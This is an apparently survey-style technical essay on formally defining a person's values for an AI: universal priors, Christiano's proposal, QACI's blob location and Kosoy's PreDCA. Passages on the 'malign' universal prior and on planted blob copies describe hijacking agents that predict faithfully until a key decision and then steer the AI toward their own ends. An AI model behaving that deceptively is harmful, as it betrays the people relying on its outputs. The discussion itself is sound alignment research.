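Penalizing slow programs is not much of a remedy, even though a universe program takes an enormous amount of computation. One standard measure, which goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹²⁰ is 399, so the universe program's penalty is at most about 399 bits. A brain model that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and covers a year of records would take about 3 × 10²² operations, which adds 75 bits. The 324-bit difference between the penalties is trivial when the programs' lengths differ by millions of bits.

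A stricter charge works better. The table shows what several rules would add to each program, using the same illustrative brain model.

| Rule | Brain model | Universe program |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the running time | 75 bits | 399 bits |
| One bit for every 10²⁰ operations | About 315 bits | 10¹⁰⁰ bits |
| Hard limit of 10³⁰ operations | Allowed | Excluded |
| Logarithm of the running time, with a direct simulation of quantum physics on a classical machine | 75 bits | About 10⁹⁰ bits |

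The last row is included because Lloyd's operations are quantum operations, which an ordinary computer may need far more steps to reproduce. The most direct way to simulate *n* two-state quantum particles on an ordinary computer is to store 2ⁿ numbers and update them all. For 300 particles, that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers. For 10⁹⁰ particles, the logarithm of the running time is itself around 10⁹⁰, so the universe program ranks below almost any other.

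Relying on that last row would be risky, because nobody has proved that a classical computer must take exponentially longer than a quantum one. A program that only has to match one person's records could also simplify the physics, for example by treating distant stars as points of light. A hard limit on running time avoids this uncertainty, since 10¹²⁰ operations exceed any reasonable limit on either kind of machine.

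A hard limit also excludes very detailed models of the person. A human body contains nearly 10²⁸ atoms. Updating each of them 10¹⁵ times a second for a year would take about 10⁵⁰ operations, so a limit of 10³⁰ operations leaves only models that would have to predict the person without tracking atoms. The designers therefore need some idea of how much computation a good enough model takes. This is a fact about brains, which they can try to learn without knowing what particles are made of. They would also do better to limit the time per reply than the total time, so that the simulated person could still think for a very long time afterwards.

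### Computable laws and the choice of machine

A universal prior covers only what a program can generate. Hutter explicitly assumes that the world is computable, meaning that some algorithm would print out all of space and time. The related physical Church–Turing thesis holds roughly that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical process can. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, uses this thesis to apply computer science to the question of whether our universe is a simulation. The thesis is a claim about physics, so a definition that depends on it still makes a physical assumption.

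Christiano's definition needs less than the full thesis. The records are finite, and for any finite string there is a program that prints it, so some program will fit the records even if the true laws are uncomputable. The hypothesis class might then leave out the true universe, but it would still include the person if some program could imitate their behavior closely enough. The definition doesn't need exact constants of nature either. Hutter notes that for well-behaved models, *n* observations justify using about ½ log₂ *n* bits for each constant. With a trillion observations, that is about 20 bits each, or 400 bits for the 20 or so constants in the standard model of particle physics. More digits would make the program longer without improving the fit.

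The prior also depends on which universal machine runs the programs. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The constant is the length of a program that makes *U* imitate *V*, and it doesn't depend on *x*. Anything simple on one machine is therefore fairly simple on the other, with the difference limited by the length of such a program. In sequence prediction, data keep arriving and eventually outweigh any fixed constant. But a value pointer has a fixed set of records, so no new data will arrive to correct the simulated person's answers.

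The constant can be large. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives program lengths for the Game of Life, a simple set of rules for a grid of cells, that range from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language. That is a difference of 720 bits, so one machine could give these rules 2⁷²⁰ times as much weight as another. In the second table above, the universe program with few other accidents is 98 million bits shorter than the brain model. A machine with the regular features of human brains built in could cut the brain model to little more than 900 million bits, just below the universe program's 902 million.

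Designers who tried to choose a machine that suits the true physics would face a problem that Pruss (2026) identifies for priors based on description length in general. If the language had to match nature's real divisions, people would have to complete much of science before they could start. He adds that the language still needs some constraint, because one that can describe only fairies briefly would give fairies an absurdly high prior probability. He suggests starting from something close to an ordinary human language.

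*is the human brain a valid choice for the universal turing machine* goes further and proposes a human as the machine, alone in an empty room with an endless notebook and instructions in English. The post argues that knowledge of physics or atoms shouldn't affect the choice. This has some appeal as a way to form beliefs, since ideas that people find simple would get short descriptions. But it wouldn't help define a value pointer, because the designers would first need a formal description of a human brain, which is what they are trying to get. An ordinary programming language is a less circular choice. It would probably give reasonable results when one program is far shorter than all its rivals, but when the lengths are close, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

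### Inputs the person never received

The simulated person will have a computer of unlimited power and perhaps millions of years to think, and nothing in the records resembles this situation. Hutter notes that for every model that fits the past, someone can construct another that fits equally well but makes different predictions from some later date. The prior assigns a higher probability to the shorter of the two, but even the shortest model that fits the records can be wrong about the person.

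A universe program could match every recorded reply without using its input. The simulated history already contains the questions, because someone really asked them, so the program only has to copy out the answers. Code for putting a different question into the simulation would make the program longer without improving its match to the records. When the definition supplies a new question, this program ignores it and returns whatever the person actually wrote next. A direct brain model has to use its input, because it has no other source for the questions.

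Designers could discourage this by choosing the recorded questions with a quantum random-number generator. If quantum events are truly random, a program that ignores its input has to specify the branch in which those questions came up. If 10 million random bits affect the replies, a program that reads the questions from its input instead could save up to 10 million bits, which could easily offset the length of the extra code. But the program might use a question only to select the branch in which the generator produced it. If the generator could never have produced a question, no such branch would exist, and the program's answer could be anything.

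Christiano's 2011 post also considers the danger of an agent with far greater resources that simulates the person and can change the person's surroundings. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the idea. It estimates that a program of 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to generate a universe in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere is using a universal prior, simulate that world, and output correct predictions until an important decision comes up. Then they could output whatever serves their own ends. The post argues that this change in behavior doesn't require a longer program, because the inhabitants decide on it themselves, and they exist because of the simple laws that the program runs.

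A critic in the thread *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the inhabitants can't know which part of their universe the program reads as its output. In the critic's example, 80 output instructions with three options each make 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help in choosing among them. The reply is that the inhabitants would be guessing, but could write their message in many places at once, such as in star-sized clumps of matter or extremely energetic collisions, and that a program is also very unlikely to read one particular camera on Earth. Both sides are estimating the relative size of tiny fractions, and neither has a calculation that settles the question. For a value pointer, a hard limit on running time is the more practical answer, because it excludes these universes along with our own.

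If all the universes are excluded, the remaining programs are models of the person, and their accuracy on new inputs depends on how much data the records contain. Suppose the recorded replies come to 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. A program that lists them is about 80 million bits long, so the shortest program that fits can't be much longer than that. The billion-bit brain model is therefore too long to be the shortest, however accurate it is. The shortest program would more likely be a general model of how people write, with corrections for this person. Brain scans could supply far more data, which may be why neuroimaging comes up in the discussion of H.

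Any trait that the records don't reveal is likely to be missing from the model. Imagine someone who is patient in every recorded reply but would become bitter after a few years alone. Code for the bitterness would make the program longer without improving the fit. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that a person shut in a box to answer a moral question might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years, and give a wrong answer out of spite. A model without such a trait might reflect more calmly, but its conclusions wouldn't be that person's.

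The reply in *What is paul-boxing?* is more optimistic. A slightly wrong simulation of a brain soon makes bad predictions, so observations of the person quickly rule it out, which makes the person easier to specify precisely. This argument works for errors that show up in the records, but it doesn't apply to someone's behavior after a thousand years of reflection, which nobody can observe. Similarly, a comment under *Formalize the meaning of “a value system for a physicalist agent”* argues that researchers can test short-term predictions about a person against reality, but will get no feedback if a procedure extracts the wrong values.

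The same reply also argues that a definition should use the model for something less delicate than extracting values directly, such as producing an instruction to do whatever people want and to ask them when the time comes. A rough model of a sensible person might well produce that instruction, but it could easily get a detailed list of values wrong. Long reflection can still magnify small errors, because the simulated person's early decisions about their surroundings affect all the later ones.

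A program that simulated the person's actual universe would include the hidden bitterness, because the address that locates the person also locates their whole brain. If quantum events are random, however, the shortest address only has to lead to a branch that matches the records. Many branches contain someone who wrote the same replies, and these people may differ in how they would cope with being alone.

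## Can a definition range over all possible physics and still find one person?

Christiano's search looks for any short program that reproduces a person's records, so it may find a universe or only a model of a brain. QACI always goes through a universe, which it finds using blobs. Leake describes this as pointing to the user "through" physics, without anyone having to decode the physics first.

A computer generates a blob of random bits, perhaps several gigabytes long, and a person looks at it. If it contains a message, the person takes about a week to write a reply and saves it as another blob. The first blob will almost certainly be noise, but the definition concerns what the person would have replied if it had contained a particular question. Expressing this mathematically requires finding the blob in some world, replacing it with the question, and finding the reply in the future of the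 altered world. Two more blobs, the "observations", contain things like a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code, and help to distinguish our world from others.

### World-states and their weights

Leake and Persson begin with a countable set of world-states, each describing everything in a universe at one moment. Countable means that the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any. Each universe starts from an initial state α, which holds the laws as well as the starting conditions, because it includes the instructions for computing what happens next. A forward function takes any state in that universe and gives a weight to each possible later state.

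The physical details come from the machine that Leake and Persson propose for running the universes, a universal quantum Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head at one position on the tape, and a finite number of internal states. The tape, the head position and the internal state together make up a world-state. At each step, a fixed operator turns one quantum distribution over world-states into the next. The starting contents of the tape are the machine's program, so different starting tapes produce universes with different laws.

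To decide how much each starting tape counts, Leake and Persson read it as a binary number *N* and give it a weight proportional to 1/(*N* + 1)². Using one more cell roughly doubles the number, which divides the weight by four. Universes with short descriptions therefore count for more, as they do under the universal prior. Later moments count for less than earlier ones. The weight of step *n* is

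$$w(n) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 (n+1)^2}$$

The factor 6/π² makes the weights of all the steps add up to 1. The starting state gets 0.61, the next step gets 0.15, and step 1,000 gets about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the weight halved at every step instead, step 1,000 would get about 10⁻³⁰¹. Leake considers anything exponentially unlikely to be effectively nonexistent, and doesn't want to treat late moments that way. When a character in the dialogue asks why the power is 2 rather than 1.01 or 37, the answer is that those would work too, but "at some point you just have to pick something".

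Leake makes the machine quantum for a similar reason. An ordinary computer may be exponentially slower at simulating a world like ours, and that slowdown would leave such a world with almost no weight.

In slightly simplified notation, the forward function is

$$F_\alpha(\omega_1)(\omega_2) = c \sum_{n_1,\,n_2} w(n_1)\,w(n_2)\,s(n_1,\omega_1)\,s(n_1+n_2,\omega_2)$$

Here *s*(*n*, ω) is the probability that a machine started in α is in state ω after *n* steps, and *c* is a constant that makes the weights of everything after α add up to 1. The formula uses a path from α to ω₁ and a path from α to ω₂ that is at least as long, but the longer path need not go through ω₁. This makes no difference in a universe with only one history, where any later state is in the future of any earlier one. But if the universe branches, the formula counts later states in every branch as the future of ω₁.

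Leake and Persson hope that this construction gives our world-state a weight that is not exponentially small. The square rule prevents time from making the weight exponentially small, but branching can still do so. If 1,000 independent events each had two equally likely outcomes, any one combination of outcomes would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and our past contains vastly more than 1,000 quantum events.

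### Finding a blob in a world

Finding a blob takes two programs. The first, *f*, splits a world-state into the blob *b* and a remainder τ (tau), which contains everything else. The second, *g*, puts a world-state together from τ and any blob of the same length. If *g* inserts a different blob, *f* must be able to read it back and get the same remainder:

$$f(g(b'',\tau)) = (b'',\tau) \text{ for every blob } b'' \text{ of the right length}$$

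In our world, *f* might contain a rule for reading a laptop's memory from the arrangement of elementary particles, and *g* a rule for changing the particles so that the memory holds something else. Nobody has to write these programs. The definition sums over all possible pairs and gives each one a weight. For a blob of *n* bits in a world-state ω, the weight is

$$K(f,g)\;\delta(\omega)\;\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{b'}\frac{\text{SimilarPasts}(\omega,\,g(b',\tau))}{R(g)+R(f)}$$

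*K* measures simplicity, giving shorter programs more weight. In the version Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit of program divides the weight by four. The definition doesn't penalize the length of τ, so the complexity of the rest of the world doesn't count against a location. The function δ is the forward function's weight for ω. For each pair of programs, the definition uses only the states with the highest δ among those where *f* finds the blob, which should be the earliest ones.

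The sum goes through every blob *b*′ that *g* could insert. *R*(*g*) and *R*(*f*) are the numbers of steps that *g* takes to build the altered world and *f* takes to read it, so slow programs get less weight. The remaining factor measures how much history the original and altered worlds have in common:

$$\text{SimilarPasts}(\omega,\omega') = \sum_{\omega_1} F_\alpha(\alpha)(\omega_1)\,F_\alpha(\omega_1)(\omega)\,F_\alpha(\omega_1)(\omega')$$

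This sums over all the states ω₁ that could have come before both worlds. It is there because the read-back condition alone leaves *f* and *g* a lot of freedom. A program could insert a question by replacing the whole Earth with something else that happens to contain the question, and *f* might still read it back correctly.

The definition has to locate four blobs: the two observations, the question and the answer. The four searches can share some background information, such as a rule for reading a computer's memory in a given physics, and its length is counted only once. If the rule takes a million bits, as in the earlier illustration, sharing it reduces the total by three million bits. Leake doesn't allow the shared information to include the observations, because *f* could then return the text of Wikipedia as a constant without finding it in any world.

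### Four bits on a small grid

Leake introduces blob location using Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A square of four live cells therefore never changes, which makes it a convenient way to store a bit.

Suppose that a six-by-six grid begins empty, with only dead cells around it. At the first step, four coin flips decide which corners get a square. (The normal rules of Life include no chance events, so this is an addition.) Reading the corners from left to right and top to bottom, a square means 1 and an empty corner means 0. In one branch, the result is 1011:

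```
##....
##....
......
......
##..##
##..##
```

The obvious pair of programs treats each corner as a unit. Its *f* outputs which corners have squares and puts the other 20 cells into τ, and its *g* fills or empties whole corners. To change the blob from 1011 to 0111, *g* deletes the top left square and adds one at the top right. The squares are too far apart to affect each other, so the new blob is as stable as the old one.

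Another pair reads and writes only the upper left cell of each corner and puts the other 32 cells into τ. This pair also passes the read-back test. But when its *g* changes 1011 to 0111, it removes one cell from the top left square and puts a single live cell in the empty corner. At the next step, the missing cell has three live neighbors and comes back, while the single cell has none and dies. The grid returns to 1011, so a question inserted this way would disappear before anyone could read it.

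Comparing pasts distinguishes these pairs. The coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, and each occurs in some branch with the same past. The whole-corner program produces one of these outcomes whichever of the 16 blobs it inserts. The single-cell program can also produce 16 grids, but only the original occurs in any branch. The average over all blobs is therefore 16 times higher for the whole-corner pair. For *n* random bits the advantage is 2ⁿ, which for a blob of several gigabytes is more than enough to make up for a longer program.

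Suppose the rules of Life are replaced with a simpler one, in which each cell copies its left neighbor, so the whole picture moves one cell to the right at every step. Both pairs of programs still work on the grid as it is just after the coin flips, because neither pair uses the rules of Life. But single cells no longer die under the new rule, so a designer could store each 1 as one live cell instead of a square. The table compares the cases.

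| Update rule | How the grid stores a 1 | Programs | Altered grids that occur in some branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Square | Whole corner | 16 of 16 |
| Life | Square | Single cell | 1 of 16 |
| Copy left neighbor | Square | Whole corner | 16 of 16 |
| Copy left neighbor | Square | Single cell | 1 of 16 |
| Copy left neighbor | Single cell | Whole corner | Programs don't find the blob |
| Copy left neighbor | Single cell | Single cell | 16 of 16 |

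The definition doesn't need to specify squares or single cells, because it favors whichever programs match the way data are stored in a given universe, even one that whoever wrote it never thought of. But what happens after the swap depends on the universe's rules. Life can support working computers, while in the sliding universe the pattern only moves to the right, so a question inserted there would stay intact forever and never be answered. Since a blob can be in a world that doesn't contain the person, the definition also needs the observations and the reply.

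### How independent of physics is this?

Orthogonal prefers data to diamonds as a target because pure information depends less on physics, and the grid example supports this. A bit string is defined only in terms of bits, unlike a diamond. If protons turned out to be made of something unexpected, a different pair of programs would read the laptop's memory, and the sum already includes that pair.

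The mathematics still makes several assumptions about the world, however. The table lists them with the result if each is false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| World-states are countable | The exact world is missing, but close approximations may remain |
| A program can compute each step | The exact world is missing, and an imitation may go wrong on new questions |
| The world has a sequence of moments | Programs have to impose an order, and different orders divide the weight |
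| A quantum computer can run the laws efficiently | The world is still included, with much less weight |
| The chosen weights for time and simplicity are suitable | Weight moves between right and wrong locations |
| Other versions of the question occur in some branch | The world is included, but the definition returns no answer |

Physics textbooks describe positions and fields with real numbers, which are uncountable. Leake replies that a program can approximate such a universe. It computes one step with one binary digit of precision, then two steps with two digits, and so on. Any moment eventually appears in a version that nobody inside could distinguish from the original.

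This works even for some systems that magnify small errors. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step and keeps only its fractional part, so that each step uses up one binary digit. A run that starts with 15 correct digits still has five after ten steps, and runs that start with more digits have more left. A constant of nature whose digits no program can compute is harder to handle. Any finite number of its digits fits on some starting tape, but no single tape produces better and better approximations forever.

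A character in the dialogue complains that these are only approximations of us. Leake answers that we could be the approximations ourselves and couldn't tell. An approximate person is probably good enough for a value pointer if they give the same reply as the real one. Whether the replies would match depends on how sensitive a week of thinking is to tiny differences, which the argument about countable sets doesn't settle.

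Halting oracles are a more serious gap. A halting oracle is a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do in every case. Leake considers giving the universal machine an oracle, or even a series of increasingly powerful ones, with the weights divided among all their steps. The mathematics would still work, but Leake leaves oracles out because ordinary computation is enough to explain the universe we see.

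That is reasonable on current evidence, but the definition can't adjust if the evidence changes. The post *is induction unformalizable?* tells a story about an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud and uses a universal prior. When the AI meets a black box that has correctly answered every halting question so far, it insists that the box is lucky, because its prior gives halting oracles zero probability. Most people would eventually accept that the box is an oracle. A prior defined with a more powerful machine would still rule out some devices. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a prior based on a stronger logic, and that prior gives zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every statement in the logic. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) extends the universal prior to objects that no ordinary program can compute, but still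 assumes that the history of the universe has a formal description.

Yudkowsky defended the universal prior in reply to Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. In Yudkowsky's view, the prior doesn't assume a computable universe. It is meant to predict at least as well as any computable method, and people's own reasoning about uncomputable things is presumably computable. This is a good answer for an AI that only has to predict what it will see. But for a definition of a person's values, one of the worlds it covers has to contain the person and the person's reply.

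If the person's world had used an oracle 1,000 times before the question appeared, a program could store the 1,000 answers and imitate that world up to that point. But the new question might lead to another use of the oracle, for which the program would have no stored answer. So an oracle in a distant galaxy wouldn't matter much, but one that affected how brains work could make the imitation give the wrong reply.

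The assumption about time is weaker than it may seem. In relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. A program that simulates the universe step by step has to use one way of dividing it into moments, and other programs will use different ones. With most of these divisions, the simulation should still contain the laptop and the person, in that order.

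The last row of the table follows from the forward function. If the universe has only one history, as in the ordinary Game of Life, inserting a different question produces a world-state that the machine never reaches from α. For that state, *s* is zero at every step, so the formula gives it no future in which to look for a reply. The definition then returns nothing, even though it has found the right person in the right world. If a quantum event generates each bit of the original blob, every possible question occurs in some branch, and inserting one amounts to finding that branch. Relying on such branches makes the definition depend on a particular view of quantum physics. Running the machine forward from the altered state itself would remove this dependence, though the comparison of pasts would need a similar change.

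One of Leake's characters asks whether the mathematics could be repaired if this whole view of the world turned out to be wrong. The character presenting the plan accepts that it might be wrong, but can't answer in advance because the repair would depend on how it is wrong. Near the end, Leake expresses limited confidence in the physics part and asks for help from someone who understands physics better. Orthogonal can therefore claim only that the definition can survive the discovery of new particles or laws that a program can compute. People would have to rewrite it if the world were not a computation of this kind.

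### Wrong locations

Even if our world is in the class, many pairs of programs will find the blobs in the wrong place. Leake calls these errors "naive" when nobody caused them on purpose. One example is a "Boltzmann blob", presumably a random arrangement of matter that happens to match the right bits. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, warns that such programs could return enough garbage to outweigh the correct answers, and that details of how the Turing machines are encoded could dominate the result.

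Leake hopes that the errors will average out. Each reply becomes a function that scores the AI's possible actions between 0 and 1, and the definition takes a weighted average of these functions. Suppose that correct locations have 1% of the weight and score a good action at 0.9 and bad ones at 0.1. The other 99% is spread evenly over 10,000 functions that score every action at random. The good action then scores 0.008 higher on average than any given bad one, and the random scores typically change this difference by about 0.004. The good action would usually beat a single bad one, but the AI chooses among an enormous number of actions. Out of a million bad ones, about 2,500 would beat a good action that had average luck. With a million random functions instead of 10,000, almost none would.

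Real garbage is unlikely to be so random. Simple functions, such as one that prefers actions whose first bit is 1, may turn up repeatedly, and their shared errors wouldn't cancel out. The earlier post suggests asking for a preference between two actions twice, reversing their order the second time, and counting the reply only if it prefers the same action both times. This would remove a function that always picks the first action listed, but not one that prefers actions whose first bit is 1.

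The exact weights matter. Under the square rule, a blob at step one billion has a millionth of the weight of one at step one million. With a power of 1.01 it would have about a thousandth, and with a power of 37 it would have 10⁻¹¹¹. Our world stays in the definition under all of these choices, but a large power could give nearly all the weight to accidental matches in the early universe.

In the grid, an accidental match could compete with the real one. Before the coin flips, a program could read four dead cells as 0000 and then reverse the first, third and fourth bits to get 1011. It has to store which bits to reverse, and under the suggested measure of simplicity these four extra bits divide its weight by 256. Only one of its 16 altered grids occurs, which divides the weight by another 16, for a total of 4,096. The real blob is in a branch with a probability of 1/16. That probability enters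 the formula three times, once through δ and twice through the comparison of pasts, which gives the same factor of 1/4,096. If time and the rest of the program's length are left out, the two matches have equal weight, and any further chance events in the real blob's past would give the false match more weight.

For the question blob, a false match like this would be harmless, because the altered starting grids have no future and so no replies. The observations are more vulnerable because they don't need to be altered. A universe without Wikipedia could count as containing it almost as much as ours does, or even more, and the observations would then do little to identify our world. This problem comes from one draft of the weighting and would disappear if our quantum events only appeared random. Otherwise, to fix it, the formula would have to stop lowering our world's weight several times for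 the same chance events.

Leake treats deliberate hijacking as a separate and harder problem. An agent that wanted to control the AI could plant copies of the blobs wherever the definition's search was most likely to find them, and the errors from those copies would all bias the result in the same direction.

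## Can a person be recognised by the computation they run, whatever the physics?

QACI finds a person through a string of bits, so its mathematics has to include programs that read bits out of matter. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) looks for a running program instead. The AI works out which programs the universe runs, decides which of them is its user, infers that program's goals and pursues them. Since the same program can run on different materials, this kind of definition might find the same person under very different physical laws. It needs a rule for deciding whether a physical world runs a given program, which Kosoy and Appel supply in their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism.

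### The trouble with bridge rules

Kosoy and Appel object to the bridge rules that an AI like AIXI needs to read its observations out of the physical world and to turn its outputs into movements. Before it has much data, such an AI assigns about the same probability to being a clump of dust in outer space as to being a robot, because a rule for reading observations out of dust is about as long as a rule for reading them out of a computer.

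Bridge rules also give some strange hypotheses short descriptions. "Every pixel is black" is easy to state in terms of an image, but takes a very long description in terms of particles. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when the image goes black is therefore only slightly longer than an ordinary one, so the AI may be seriously uncertain about what will happen if someone covers the camera.

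If designers wrote the AI's goal in a fixed ontology of people and paperclips, and attached to each hypothesis a map from its physics to that ontology, the map would be another bridge rule. It would also make it simple to specify a hypothesis in which a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red. Kosoy and Appel attach value to computations instead. In a later discussion, Kosoy explained that the theory deals with changes of ontology through the assumption that the correct ontology consists of computations and the facts about them that physics reveals. Someone who thinks that a person has to consist of living cells would reject this assumption.

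### Physical states and program outputs

The theory starts with a finite list of programs. Γ (gamma) is the set of all ways to assign an output to every program on the list, including wrong ones. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 give four assignments. Φ (phi) is a set of physical states, where a state can be the complete history of a universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one can be about atoms and another about fields. A hypothesis is a pair (Φ, Θ), in which Θ (theta) is a joint belief about outputs and states:

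$$\Theta \in \square(\Gamma \times \Phi)$$

The square means that Θ is a set of probability distributions. The agent doesn't treat some distributions in the set as more likely than others, and it judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. Nothing in Θ has to refer to a camera, so the hypothesis needs no bridge rule.

The bridge transform, Br, uses Θ to determine which programs are running. It adds a variable α (alpha), the set of output assignments that are consistent with the physical facts. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the physical facts determine that output and the program counts as running. If α leaves the output completely open, nothing in the physical world depends on it. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later presentation of the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9. If α contained one assignment in which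 the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42, nobody could ever have typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

Formally, the transform produces a set of distributions over triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* is the true assignment and *x* is the physical state. A distribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

$$y \in \alpha \ \text{ for every triple with positive probability}$$

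$$\operatorname{pr}\,\chi\,s_*\,\theta \in \Theta \ \text{ for every function } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The first condition requires the true outputs to be consistent with the physical facts. To check the second, we replace each *y* with *s*(*y*) and leave α and *x* unchanged. Then χ (chi) discards every triple in which the new assignment isn't in α, and pr drops α from the rest. The original hypothesis must allow the result. This means it must allow any change to the outputs that stays consistent with the physical facts. Discarding triples can leave a total probability below 1, which these sets permit.

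### A lamp and one program

Suppose the whole world is a lamp that is either on or off, and there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1. The agent doesn't know which output it gives. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. If the program weren't running, α would contain both outputs, and the hypothesis would have to allow the output to change from 0 to 1 while the lamp stays off. It doesn't allow this, so α can contain only the actual output, and the program must be running.

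Under another hypothesis, the lamp is off whatever the program outputs. Changing the output then conflicts with nothing, so the program need not be running. For a noisy lamp, Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability of "not running" is 1 minus the total variation distance between the lamp's behavior under the two outputs. Since the lamp has two states, that distance is the difference between its probability of being on under one output and under the other.

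| The lamp | Probability of "on" if the output is 0 | Probability of "on" if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the output in reverse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is always off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is noisy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The noisy lamp behaves as if it showed the output half the time and was independent of it the other half. The calculation would give the same answers for anything else with the same probabilities, such as a magnet or a neuron.

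The test for whether a program is running works only if the agent doesn't already know the program's output. If a hypothesis already fixes the output at 0, changing it to 1 conflicts with the hypothesis, so the program counts as running even if the lamp is always off. Kosoy says that with a single ordinary probability distribution, more or less every program would always be running. So what is running depends partly on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel tentatively reply that an agent who has learned a fact is part of the universe, so the universe now contains that fact. They leave open whether an AI and its user would have to agree about what is running, which matters if the AI is supposed to find the user by the computation they run.

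### From coarse states to fine ones

A value pointer would be fragile if every advance in physics could change its answer about whether a person is there. Kosoy and Appel prove a result that partly rules this out. For any map *t* from fine states to coarse ones,

$$(\mathrm{id}\times t)_*\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\subseteq \mathrm{Br}\big((\mathrm{id}\times t)_*\Theta\big)$$

The left side applies the transform to the fine model and then drops the detail, while the right side drops the detail first. Every possibility on the left is also on the right, so a finer model can rule out possibilities but can't add any. If the coarse model implies that a program is running, the fine model therefore does too.

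For example, suppose a computer chip sits next to the lamp that is always off, and the chip is warm if the program outputs 1 and cool if it outputs 0. A model of the lamp alone doesn't determine whether the program is running, but a model that includes the chip shows that it is. Extra detail doesn't always help, though. If dust settles differently on a lit lamp than on an unlit one, but doesn't otherwise depend on the program, adding the dust to the model changes nothing. Kosoy and Appel also prove that when the fine detail depends on the outputs only through the coarse state, the coarse and detailed models give the same answer about programs.

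So a model of someone's speech and typing could already establish that the computations behind them are running, and a discovery about quarks wouldn't undo it. This holds only if the coarse model is true as far as it goes. If the finer model contradicts it, neither result applies. Small errors do little harm when all the sets are finite, because the transform then changes continuously, but with infinite sets it can jump. For example, suppose a lamp is very slightly brighter when a program's output is 1. The program counts as running however small the difference in brightness is, but it might not if there is no difference.

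The theory also covers the diamond maximizer. The designers choose any theory in which diamonds are well defined, such as classical chemistry, and a stretch of history counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel think human values could work similarly, with a "theory of people" implicit in our brains in place of chemistry. The chosen theory can be incomplete, but they hadn't worked out how to handle a probabilistic one. A harder question is whether real carbon runs classical chemistry at all. If classical chemistry predicts slightly wrong positions for the atoms, real carbon doesn't determine the exact outputs of the chemistry simulation.

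The framework itself still depends on some physics. The original version used finite sets of ordinary states, which suit classical physics better than quantum physics. It left the quantum case as an open problem, and a follow-up in February 2024 proposed a solution.

### Detecting the user

PreDCA looks for the user among the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Let *G* be the AI's program and *H* another agent in the universe that Θ describes. A policy is a complete rule for responding to inputs. *H* is a precursor of *G* if there is a policy σ such that *G* never runs when *H* follows σ in Θ. An engineer who starts the AI by pressing a key is a precursor, because one possible policy is not to press it.

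Many other people are precursors too, including the engineer's ancestors. Kosoy narrows the search by measuring how closely each agent and the AI affect each other. The test is how much a random action by the agent reveals about what the AI later observes, and how soon, and the same in the other direction. Someone who reads every symbol on the AI's screen and types replies interacts with it much more closely than a distant ancestor does.

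The definition fails in the most obvious case, where Θ already implies that the engineer pressed the key. "The engineer didn't press it" then contradicts Θ, so the theory doesn't determine what would follow. To fix this, Kosoy proposes considering slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open. Kosoy also listed possible "major conceptual holes" in the definition of a precursor among the main concerns about the proposal.

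Once the AI has a candidate, it has to work out what the candidate wants. The theory measures how good *H* is at achieving a utility function *U* by comparing it with random policies. In simplified notation,

$$g(H \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,U(\pi)\ge U(H^*)\,\big]$$

Here *H*\* is the policy *H* follows, and ξ (xi) is the distribution that supplies the random policies π. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as *H*, then *g* is 10 bits. PreDCA looks for programs and utility functions with a high value of *g*(*H* | *U*) − *K*(*U*), where *K*(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function.

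Suppose someone chooses between a red and a green fruit 20 times and always takes the red one. If ξ gives all policies equal weight, only one in 2²⁰ does as well at getting red fruit, so *g* is 20. If "prefer red" takes 8 bits to describe, its score is 20 − 8 = 12. A utility function that lists all 20 choices also has a *g* of 20, but it might take 25 bits to describe, which gives a score of 20 − 25 = −5.

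A reader of an early summary of PreDCA pointed out that this can go wrong with more data. Suppose a person follows their real preferences in 90% of their two-way choices, those preferences have a fairly short description, and an exact description of the person's brain takes a billion bits. After about 2.1 billion choices, "do exactly what this brain does" scores higher than the real preferences, and every mistake the person made becomes part of the goal. Kosoy and Appel suggest a ξ that favors simple policies. A policy drawn at random from ξ then copies the brain with a probability of about one in 2 to the power of a billion, however long the record is, so *g* stops growing and the copying function scores about zero. But this also limits the score of the real preferences, because a short program that searches for the best policy would do better than the person. Kosoy also treats *g* as depending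 on how much computing a policy takes, which would count against such a search.

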